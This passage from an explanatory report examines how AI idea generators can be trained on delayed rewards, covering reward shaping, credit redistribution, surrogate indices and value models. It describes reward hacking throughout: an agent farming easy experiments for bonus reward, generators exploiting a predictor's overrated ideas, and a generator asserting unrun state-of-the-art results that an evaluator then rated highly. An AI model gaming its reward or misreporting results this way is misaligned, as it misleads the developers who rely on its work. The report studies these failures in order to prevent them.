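Developers may also want to train an agent to choose which experiments to run on an idea. The long wait for trial results would slow training, so they might add a bonus of 0.2 for every encouraging cell result. But five such results would then earn as much reward as a successful treatment, and the agent could earn the most by running easy cell experiments forever.

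Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. They give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add a bonus for moving from s to the next state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding bonuses of this form is called potential-based reward shaping. It leaves the best policy unchanged, even if the potentials are badly chosen. Any other bonus for moving between states can change the best policy in some problems.

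Without discounting, the bonuses add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, because the potentials in between cancel. The starting potential is the same whatever the agent does. If the final potential is always zero, every course of action therefore receives the same total bonus, and only the real reward can make one better than another.

With the protein example's values as potentials, the bonuses are +0.10 after the cell test, +0.25 after the animal test and −0.40 when the trial ends. They total −0.05 whether the trial succeeds or fails. A success also earns the real reward of 1, so the total reward at the last step is 0.60. The total reward at each step equals the temporal-difference error in the table.

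The potential must be zero when an episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between a goal with a reward of 0 and one with a reward of 100. If the first keeps a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10, the shaped totals are 1,000 and 110, and the agent learns to choose the goal with a reward of 0. In research, the equivalent mistake would be letting an abandoned programme keep the credit for its promising animal results. An agent could then collect promising results and never start a trial.

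Training a generator on its initial credit of 0.03 and then stopping replaces the outcome with the estimate, so it isn't shaping. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, calls this reward replacement and points out that the guarantee for shaping doesn't cover it. To keep the guarantee, developers would have to subtract the estimate and add the real outcome when it arrived, perhaps sixteen model generations later. Shaping is therefore more useful for training an agent that runs experiments than for training the generator.

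The potentials can also improve during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on a 2012 proof that this doesn't change the best policy. However, when developers subtract a stage's potential at the end of a trial, they need to use the value they originally recorded. Suppose the agent receives +0.25 when the potential rises from 0.15 to 0.40, and developers then retrain the value model so that it assigns 0.60 to the same stage. If they subtract 0.60 instead of 0.40, the agent loses 0.20 for having reached that stage.

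Bahrpeyma is more cautious about potentials that depend on what the agent has learned. The proof then applies to a larger problem that includes the agent's learning, so it doesn't guarantee that the best policy for the original problem is unchanged.

### Moving the reward to earlier steps

Shaping adds bonuses that later cancel. RUDDER moves the final reward itself to the steps that made it more likely. It does this in three stages:

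- **Predict.** A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence in order and keeps a memory of it, studies completed attempts. It learns to predict the final return at every step.
- **Redistribute.** Each step receives the prediction after it minus the prediction before it.
- **Compensate.** Any difference between the predicted and actual return is added at the end, so the total stays the same.

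The best policy stays the same even if the predictions are poor, because the total reward for each attempt doesn't change. Good predictions speed up learning because the agent can judge a step by the reward right after it.

Suppose a laboratory's record of the protein project contains 30 decisions. If the predicted return rises from 0.15 to 0.30 when the chemists replace the compound, that decision receives a credit of 0.15. The proposal would receive a credit of 0.03, as before, because the first prediction exceeds the baseline by that amount.

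A simple predictor could give all the credit to the animal result and none to the compound, because once its input shows that the animals improved, it can predict the return from that alone. Arjona-Medina and colleagues try to prevent this by giving the network mainly what changed at each step. The network then has to store the change of compound to predict the return well.

One test of RUDDER resembles the situation of an idea generator. An agent makes a single choice, then chance leads it down a branching path, and every point it visits adds to a reward given at the end. RUDDER learned the better choice much faster than Monte Carlo learning, and the difference grew with the delay. The benefit was less consistent across 52 Atari games, where adding RUDDER to a standard algorithm sped up learning on 32 games and slowed it on the other 20. The gains were largest in games with long delays.

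RUDDER works poorly on very long sequences, and a spurious change in its prediction creates a false reward. Its network also learns only from completed attempts, which is a larger obstacle for science because a drug programme takes a decade, while a game-playing agent can complete thousands of attempts in a day. RUDDER could help drug developers learn more from old project records, but they would still have to wait for the first projects to finish.

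*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a cruder method called IRCR, which gives every step an equal share of the return. Each of the 30 decisions in a successful project would earn 0.033. IRCR makes no predictions that could be wrong, but it would take many projects to show that the choice of compound mattered more than a routine decision.

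### Combining several early measures

Economists face a similar wait when they want to know whether job training helps people years later. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) combine several short-term outcomes into a surrogate index, which is a prediction of the long-term outcome. They fit the index on older data that contain both short-term and long-term outcomes. In a new experiment, they calculate the index for each person and compare the averages of the treated and untreated groups.

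They tested this on a job-training experiment in California with nine years of results. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on long-term average employment. The standard error was 35% smaller than that of an estimate based on the real long-term outcomes because the index, like bootstrapping, leaves out much of the chance variation in what happens later.

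For research ideas, the index could combine the response in cells, the amount of compound that reaches the diseased tissue, and the response in animals. It gives the right answer only if these measures carry the idea's whole effect on the outcome. Economists call this assumption surrogacy. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states it as

A ⊥ Y | S, X

where A is the treatment (here, the choice of idea), Y is the long-term outcome, S is the set of short-term measures and X is what was known beforehand. In words, once someone knows S and X, learning which idea produced them reveals nothing more about Y.

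Suppose two ideas about different proteins have identical results in cells and animals, so the index assigns 0.40 to both. The heart needs the second protein, but the damage from blocking it appears only after the animal study ends. The first idea has a 0.40 chance of success, but the second has a 0.10 chance because of the heart damage, which no measure in the index detects. Adding a long-term heart test would fix this case, but someone would first have to think of the risk to the heart.

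More early measures usually help, but *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that they may not be enough, because something unobserved can influence both the measures and the outcome. For example, a skilled laboratory may get clear results in animals and also design better trials. The index would then attribute some of the effect of the laboratory's skill to the animal results, and overestimate ideas that did well in animals in other laboratories.

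The index also assumes comparability, meaning that the early measures predict the outcome equally well in the old and new data. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out that this assumption is demanding when the data differ greatly. Records of human scientists' ideas may be a poor guide to a generator's ideas, especially after training has pushed the generator towards ideas that score well on the early measures.

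Training on an index has some precedent. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) uses one to decide which customers should get a discount, with the aim of keeping them longer. A business can check such a policy on many customers within a few years, but in drug development the check would take longer and involve far fewer cases.

### Correcting many estimates with a few outcomes

Developers can measure how far a value model's estimates are off without testing every idea. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large number of predictions with a small number of real outcomes. For an average, the formula is

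corrected average = average prediction for all ideas − (average prediction for tested ideas − average outcome of tested ideas)

Suppose a value model predicts an average success rate of 30% for 1,000 ideas. Developers pick 50 at random and test them. The model's average prediction for those 50 was 29%, but only 9 of them, or 18%, succeed. The prediction was 11 points too high for the tested ideas, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 is 30% minus 11 points, or 19%.

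The 95% confidence interval is the corrected figure plus or minus

1.96 × √(σ²₍f−Y₎/n + σ²₍f₎/N)

Here n is the number of tested ideas (50) and N is the number in the full set (1,000). The first σ² is the variance of the prediction errors, and the second is the variance of the predictions. Suppose the predictions have a standard deviation of 15 points, and differences in predictions match differences in success rates. The interval is then about 19% ± 10 points, or 9% to 29%. Narrowing it to ± 5 points would take about 200 tested ideas.

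The 50 outcomes alone would have given 18% ± 11 points, so the predictions add little. Rearranging the formula shows why:

19% = 18% + (30% − 29%)

The corrected figure is the actual success rate of the tested ideas, plus a small adjustment because those ideas were slightly less promising than average. Predictions help more when they explain most of the difference between successes and failures. When they are poor, the plain formula can give a wider interval than using the outcomes alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by estimating how much weight to give the predictions and reducing the adjustment accordingly.

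The 50 ideas have to be a random sample because the model's highest predictions tend to include its largest overestimates. Suppose the top 50 had an average prediction of 60% and succeeded 30% of the time. Applying that 30-point correction to all 1,000 ideas would put their estimated success rate at zero. Developers can make promising ideas more likely to be tested, provided that every idea has a known chance of selection and each result is weighted by the inverse of that chance. An idea with a 10% chance of selection would count ten times.

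The value model also must not have trained on the outcomes used to check it, or its errors will look too small. With only 50 outcomes, setting some aside for the check leaves even fewer for training. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic, 2023) describes a way to use all of them for both training and checking. Developers could split the 50 into five groups of ten and train five versions of the model, each on four groups. They would then check each version on the group left out of its training.

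Subtracting 11 points from every estimate doesn't affect the generator's training, because the baseline also falls by 11 points and every advantage stays the same. To improve training, developers need to correct each kind of idea separately. If the model overrates protein-blocking ideas by 20 points and gene-repair ideas by 2, separate corrections change which kind the generator learns to favor. But with 25 tested ideas of each kind, the uncertainty in each corrected figure grows to about ±14 points, so small differences between kinds will be impossible to detect for a long time.

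### A combined training loop

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried part of such a loop on AI experiments in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. A language model predicted how much each proposed change to an AI system would help. The predictions determined which changes to test, and the results informed the next round. With a budget of 24 experiments, giving the model records of earlier experiments on the same system increased the best improvement by 15.8% over giving it none. Records from other systems increased it by 11.6%. The model learned by reading the records, without changes to its weights.

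A loop for training an idea generator would also have to update its weights and cope with results that take years. With 1,000 ideas and enough money for 100 tests, it could work like this:

1. **Propose.** The generator writes 1,000 ideas. Developers save each one with its date, the evidence available at the time and the version of the model that proposed it.
2. **Estimate.** The value model predicts each idea's chance of success with a typical executor. Developers subtract the baseline and update the generator on the difference, using small steps until real outcomes have confirmed that the estimates are useful.
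3. **Test a random share as well as the best.** Developers send 50 randomly chosen ideas for testing, along with the 50 most promising of the rest. The promising ideas are more likely to produce discoveries, and the random ones show how wrong the estimates are. If a test fails its controls, the laboratory repeats it.
4. **Update the estimates at milestones.** When results from cells or animals arrive, the value model revises its estimates for those ideas and learns from the changes. The generator receives no direct credit for these later steps. Developers also record who ran each test.
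5. **Retrain the value model when final results arrive.** Developers start with the estimates closest to the outcome and work backwards, allowing for ideas that are still pending. They use the random 50 to correct the estimates for each kind of idea, then return to the first step with the improved value model.

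## How well are results predicted in advance?

A training loop that runs on interim estimates needs a value model that predicts well. Researchers have tested how well experts, markets and language models predict experimental results, but nearly always for experiments whose results arrive soon.

### Experts and prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract pays $1 when a replication succeeds and trades at $0.70, the traders collectively put the chance of success at about 70%. Anna Dreber and colleagues ran such markets on a large project that repeated published psychology experiments, and reported the results in 2015. Psychologists traded with money from the organisers before they knew the replication results. If a price above $0.50 counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right about 29 of 41 studies, or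 71%. Only 16 of the 41 replicated, so predicting failure every time would have been right 61% of the time.

In 2021, Gordon and colleagues pooled this project with three later ones, covering 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. The markets were right 73% of the time. Prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the results, and the average answers in a survey of the same experts had a correlation of 0.56, so trading added little to asking the experts directly.

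These experts also had an easier job than a value model would, because they could read the original paper, including its sample size and the strength of its evidence. Findings with stronger original evidence replicated more often. A value model judging a new idea about a protein would have no earlier result of that kind to use.

Prediction markets are much harder to run when the result is ten years away. Suppose traders believe that an idea has a 40% chance of success. If they could earn 5% a year elsewhere, a contract that pays $1 in ten years is worth only about $0.25 to them, so the price understates their belief. The market could fix this by paying interest on the money staked. But even if the price is $0.40, a trader who is sure that the true chance is 45% can expect a profit beyond the interest of only 12.5% over the decade. That is about 1.2% a year, which is hardly enough to justify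 reading the literature. Traders can take profits earlier by selling once the price rises, but then they gain from guessing what other traders will believe next year, so their reward again depends on how promising the idea is judged to be. The organisers must also decide what happens to bets on ideas that nobody tests.

### Predicting machine learning experiments

A language model can estimate how well each of a million ideas will work, with no need to pay traders. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested such estimates in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, using pairs of ideas from conference papers. The two ideas in each pair had the same goal, such as getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training, and the model predicted which would do better on most of the benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers.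 On 1,585 pairs that each included an idea published after the model's training data ended, it was right 77% of the time.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52% with the same search tool, which Wen and colleagues call no better than guessing. That may understate its ability a little, because they asked about every pair twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. If the model had contradicted itself on 20% of pairs, for example, a score of 52% would mean it got 65% of the others right. Fine-tuning may have taught it, in part, to answer consistently.

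The comparison with people used 45 harder-than-average pairs about language models. Groups of five experts, voting by majority, were correct on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance, and the fine-tuned system was correct on 29 (64.4%). Most of the experts had published on the topic they were judging, but they spent about nine minutes on each pair, so the result is weak evidence of how well a researcher might predict after a week of thought.

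Published ideas are also an unusual sample, because people mostly write papers about ideas that worked. The most relevant test for an idea generator therefore used 35 unpublished human and AI ideas that researchers had carried out for the Stanford project described earlier. The system predicted whether each idea would beat its baseline method. Excluding ties, it was correct on 21 of 33 ideas (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

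Newer studies test predictions of an improvement's size as well as its direction. The research world models described in the previous section, which Wang and colleagues used to choose experiments, come from a larger study of 2,653 experiments in nine settings, from training small language models to making a finished model run faster. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the proposals matches the real one and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Across five settings, giving the predictor records of earlier experiments in the same setting raised the average rank correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test on five settings, records from other settings raised it from 0.63 to 0.73.

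Records helped far more than a better model or more reasoning did. In one setting, Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models, and the worst model with records (a correlation of 0.64) beat the best model without them (0.62). Raising one model's reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased its correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it records at the lowest effort increased it to 0.89.

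Past results can also mislead a predictor. One proposal changed the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, to a variant of Muon. A simple predictor averaged the results of the most similar past experiments. Most of them had helped, so it predicted an improvement of 0.018 on the study's measure of prediction error. The change made the model worse by 0.036. The past experiments came from other settings, while the setting under test already used Muon, so a variant of it had much less to improve. A language model with no records predicted that the change would make the model worse by 0.035, evidently because it could use the description of the starting point. Similarly, a drug that helps untreated patients may do nothing for patients who already take another drug with the same effect.

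These gains in accuracy led to better choices of experiment, as in the 24-experiment search in the previous section. In a task of picking three proposals out of 16, random choices fell short of the best available result by 0.011 on average. The predictor's choices fell short by 0.0025 without records and by 0.0012 with records from other settings.

### Do the recent results disagree?

Two other studies from October 2026 seem to point in different directions. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) conclude that predictions can help to prioritise experiments but can't replace them. They had models propose changes to solutions for eight past data-science competitions, ran the changes, and analysed 269 of them. Predictions from the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, explained 49% of the variance in the results, and those from the worst,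 Kimi K3, explained 13%. In 82% of cases, Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports that the same Opus 5.5 beats human experts at designing experiments. The model proposed experiments on eight AI research tasks, and a separate coding agent carried them out. Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time of the best expert to reach the same score, although the 95% interval for the ratio of the expert's time to the model's runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

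These findings are compatible, because a researcher who sees each result before choosing the next experiment can do well with mediocre predictions. The models looked less impressive when Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction itself, on 1,173 experiments from four of their tasks. Predicting that each experiment would score the same as the one before it gave an average error of 0.61, on a scale where 1 is the typical change between experiments. Repeating some experiments with different random seeds showed that even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.21. The best models' error was about halfway between these two figures.

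The accuracy figures also differ less than they seem to, because the studies use different measures. Explaining 49% of the variance corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.70, which is between the averages that Wang and colleagues found, 0.51 without records and 0.77 with them. The remaining differences depend partly on the tasks. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of their ideas to make the score worse, and telling good ideas from bad ones is easier than ranking ideas that were all meant to help. But they ran each idea only once, so some of the variance that the models failed to explain was probably due to chance.

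To check whether the result depended on which model wrote the code, two models each implemented the same 66 ideas. Their results were nearly identical for 58 of them. The choice of model mattered much less than in the Stanford experiments described earlier, where Claude could run twice as many of its own ideas as GPT-5 could. But each of the 66 ideas here was a single, precisely described change to a working program. When an idea left choices open, the two models in effect ran different experiments.

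I would interpret one of their findings differently.

The paper reports that every model underestimates how much an idea will change the score, because when the real change was 1 unit, Opus 5.5 predicted only 0.61 units on average. But even well-calibrated forecasts vary less than the results when the outcome is uncertain. Someone choosing between ideas needs to know the average real change when the model predicts 1 unit. For Opus 5.5, dividing the share of variance explained (0.49) by the slope (0.61) gives about 0.80 units. Its forecasts were therefore about a quarter too large for choosing ideas, and by the same calculation the other four models exaggerated more.

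### Predictions outside machine learning

Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues tested how well language models and neuroscientists could predict neuroscience results (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). They took abstracts of recent papers and wrote a second version of each with the results changed. Language models picked the real version 81% of the time on average, and neuroscientists 63%. The researchers looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none.

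Even without memorisation, the rest of the abstract may reveal some of the answer, because people who knew the result wrote it and their choice of background and emphasis can hint at the outcome. Wen and colleagues consider the task easy for this kind of reason, and note that even a small fine-tuned model scored over 80%. By contrast, a value model has to judge a proposal from someone who doesn't know the result either.

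In a cleaner test from social science, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict 476 effects from 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In their 2024 working paper, the predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for studies still unpublished when the model's training data ended, so leakage doesn't explain the result. *Nature* published the study in 2026. According to Bansal and colleagues, the models overestimate effect sizes.

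This is impressive, but survey experiments may be unusually easy for language models to predict. They measure how people respond to a piece of text, and the models were trained on an enormous amount of text in which people respond to each other. There is no comparable record of how proteins behave in patients. The surveys also took days or weeks to run rather than years.

### Value models as rewards

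Developers have already trained idea generators on value models that predict how many citations a paper will receive. Citations measure uptake rather than truth, but they arrive years after the idea, so they offer one test of training on predictions of a delayed outcome.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a model called Scientific Judge on about 720,000 pairs of papers. Each pair came from the same field and period, and the model predicted from the titles and abstracts which paper had more citations. The most accurate version was right about 83% of pairs, both in the main test and in a separate test on papers from 2025, after the training period. Inconsistent answers counted as wrong, which is why one small model scored only 5% before training. The 2025 papers had little time to collect citations, so that test measures early popularity more than lasting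 influence.

A small version of Scientific Judge then supplied the rewards for training an idea generator called Scientific Thinker. The generator wrote several follow-up ideas for each starting paper, the judge compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. To evaluate the training, Tong and colleagues asked three other language models which of two ideas had more potential impact. The larger trained generator beat its untrained version 81.5% of the time.

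Most of that gain didn't depend on learning from citations. When the untrained version of the judge supplied the rewards, the generator still won 73% of the time. Two equally good generators would each win half the time, so learning from citations accounts for about 8 of the 31 points of improvement. The rest came from training on the judgments of a language model that hadn't learned from citations, and the three evaluators' judgments probably overlap with those to some extent. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas.

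Kale and colleagues used a value model to predict which of the five citation classes described in the first section an idea belonged to, given the idea and its research goal. The model was right 48% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-5, and within one class 91% of the time. They then used it to train an idea generator and had three language models judge whether the generated ideas were impactful compared with a published idea for the same goal. The share judged impactful by majority vote rose from 31% before training to 52% after.

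The three judges again rated the ideas without anyone running the experiments. All three rated the ideas higher after training, but they disagreed on how good the ideas were. GPT-4.1 rated 53% of the untrained model's ideas as impactful, while GPT-5.1 gave that rating to 3% of the same ideas.

A value model trained on descriptions of real papers could easily learn to favor text that sounds like a successful paper. In one example that Kale and colleagues publish, the trained generator proposes a way to detect people who fool face recognition with photographs or masks. The idea includes the claim that its method can "achieve state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets" with much less labelled data, although no one had run such an experiment. The evaluation rated the idea as impactful and described its detail favorably. One example can't show how common this is, or whether the claim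 affected the score.

The recommendation-system study by Zou and colleagues, described earlier, is more convincing because their value model was trained on measured results and they tested the generator's new ideas.

### What training does to a predictor

A predictor's accuracy is measured on a particular set of ideas. Training a generator against the predictor changes the ideas being scored, because proposals with high predicted values become more common. A predicted value can be high because the idea is good or because the predictor is wrong about it.

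Choosing the best of a fixed set already has this effect. Suppose the true merits of ideas have a standard deviation of 1, and the prediction errors have the same standard deviation and are independent of merit. The predictor then explains half of the variance, about as much as Opus 5.5 did. Out of 1,000 ideas, the one with the highest prediction will have an average predicted merit of about 4.6 but a true merit of only 2.3, which is still very good. Developers can correct the exaggeration by halving every prediction, which doesn't change the ranking.

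Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose that one idea in 1,000 contains a phrase or a technique that the predictor wildly overrates, and that these ideas are worth no more than average. A test on 1,000 ordinary ideas would barely notice. But the chance that the highest-rated idea is one of the overrated ones rises quickly with the number of candidates:

| Candidates | Chance that the top idea is an overrated one |
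|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% |

When reinforcement learning trains a generator on a predictor's scores, each time the generator produces an idea that the predictor overrates, the update makes similar ideas more likely. A predictor could be nearly perfect on ordinary ideas and still be wrong about almost everything the trained generator proposes.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured this effect in 2022, in work on chatbots. They let a large reward model play the part of the truth and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. Then they selected or trained a chatbot's answers to please the small models, and checked what the large one thought. Its score at first rose and then fell, even as the small models' scores kept rising. For picking the best of n answers, the true score followed the formula

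R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far the selection has moved from the chatbot's ordinary answers, α is how quickly the true score improves at first, and β is how quickly errors offset that improvement. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at 1 with about 150 candidates and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. The decline was smaller with larger imitators and with imitators trained on more data. Because the "true" score also came from a model, the experiment shows the shape of the problem but does not show how soon it would appear with research ideas.

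Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained a generator to propose changes to how small language models are built and trained. They estimate that testing all 25,600 proposals in a typical training run would take over a million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million, so they used a language model's predictions as rewards instead. When that predictor relied on a fixed set of past experiments, its rankings of the generator's new proposals got worse as training went on and eventually became worse than random.

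As a remedy, Lin and colleagues periodically paused to run some of the proposals the predictor rated highest and added the real results to its records. This targets the errors that training is about to exploit. They then ran the finished generator's proposals in settings it had not trained on. The table gives their results for ordinary language models, which write text one word at a time. The gain is the reduction in prediction error, in thousandths of a bit per byte.

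| Generator | Average gain | Proposals that made things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.9 | 70% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 past records | 4.0 | 41% |
| GPT-6-sol | 6.5 | 53% |
| GPT-6-sol with 300 past records | 6.2 | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 17.1 | 39% |

The gains come from real runs, so they are much better evidence than a language model's opinion. But the trained generator beat GPT-6-sol with records in only 52% of direct comparisons, so its higher average must come from larger margins when it wins than when it loses. Nearly four in ten of its proposals still did harm.

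Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, explain mathematically why a longer training run doesn't remove the problem. They write the predicted reward as

predicted reward = true reward + bias + noise

The noise tends to average out, but the bias pushes the generator in the same wrong direction at every step. The bound on how far the generator ends up from the best achievable result includes a term proportional to the square of the bias, and further training does not shrink that term.

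They therefore actually run about 10% of the solution groups and use the results to learn a correction from predicted to actual scores, which they update throughout training. They also weight the real results more heavily in the generator's updates when the predictor is doing badly. They report that training was three to four times faster than with real runs alone, and that the trained agents did at least as well.

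The correction can stretch or compress the scale of predictions, but it never reverses their order. If the predictor scores a bad solution above a good one, the bad one still scores at least as high after the correction. The generator can learn that this ranking is wrong only from the real runs.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) recommends another approach when real runs are limited, which is to use them for decisions where the predictor has low confidence. This saves effort on easy cases but misses ideas that the predictor is confidently wrong about, which are the ones that training finds. Running the highest-rated proposals catches more of these ideas. Developers would still need some randomly chosen tests, as in the previous section, to know how far off the estimates are overall.

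### From hours to years

All the machine learning results in this section arrived quickly. Bansal and colleagues stopped each run after 15 minutes. The experiments that Wang and colleagues collected averaged 65 GPU-hours, or about eight hours on a machine with eight GPUs. No study here shows that a value model can predict whether an idea will become a validated result ten years later.

The methods that worked best also depend on that speed. Lin and colleagues kept their predictor accurate by repeatedly running the generator's latest proposals. In the protein example, each round would take about a decade, and the generator would have to pause training in the meantime or train on an increasingly outdated predictor. Developers could check the predictor against cell experiments every few weeks, but that would keep it accurate only about cells. Slow fields would also benefit less from past records,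 since they have few complete ones.

What a model learns from old records may also be out of date. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in 2021, on the same pairs as GPT-4.1, and it reached only 54%. They suspect that it lacked recent knowledge as well as reasoning ability. A value model for ten-year outcomes can be up to date on the literature, but its newest complete training examples will always be ideas from a decade earlier.

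Testing such a model in 2026 on drugs that entered trials in 2012 is hard, because a current language model's training data probably includes the results. A fair test would need a model trained only on text from before 2012, and there is far less of that text. The alternative is to record predictions about today's ideas and wait for the results.
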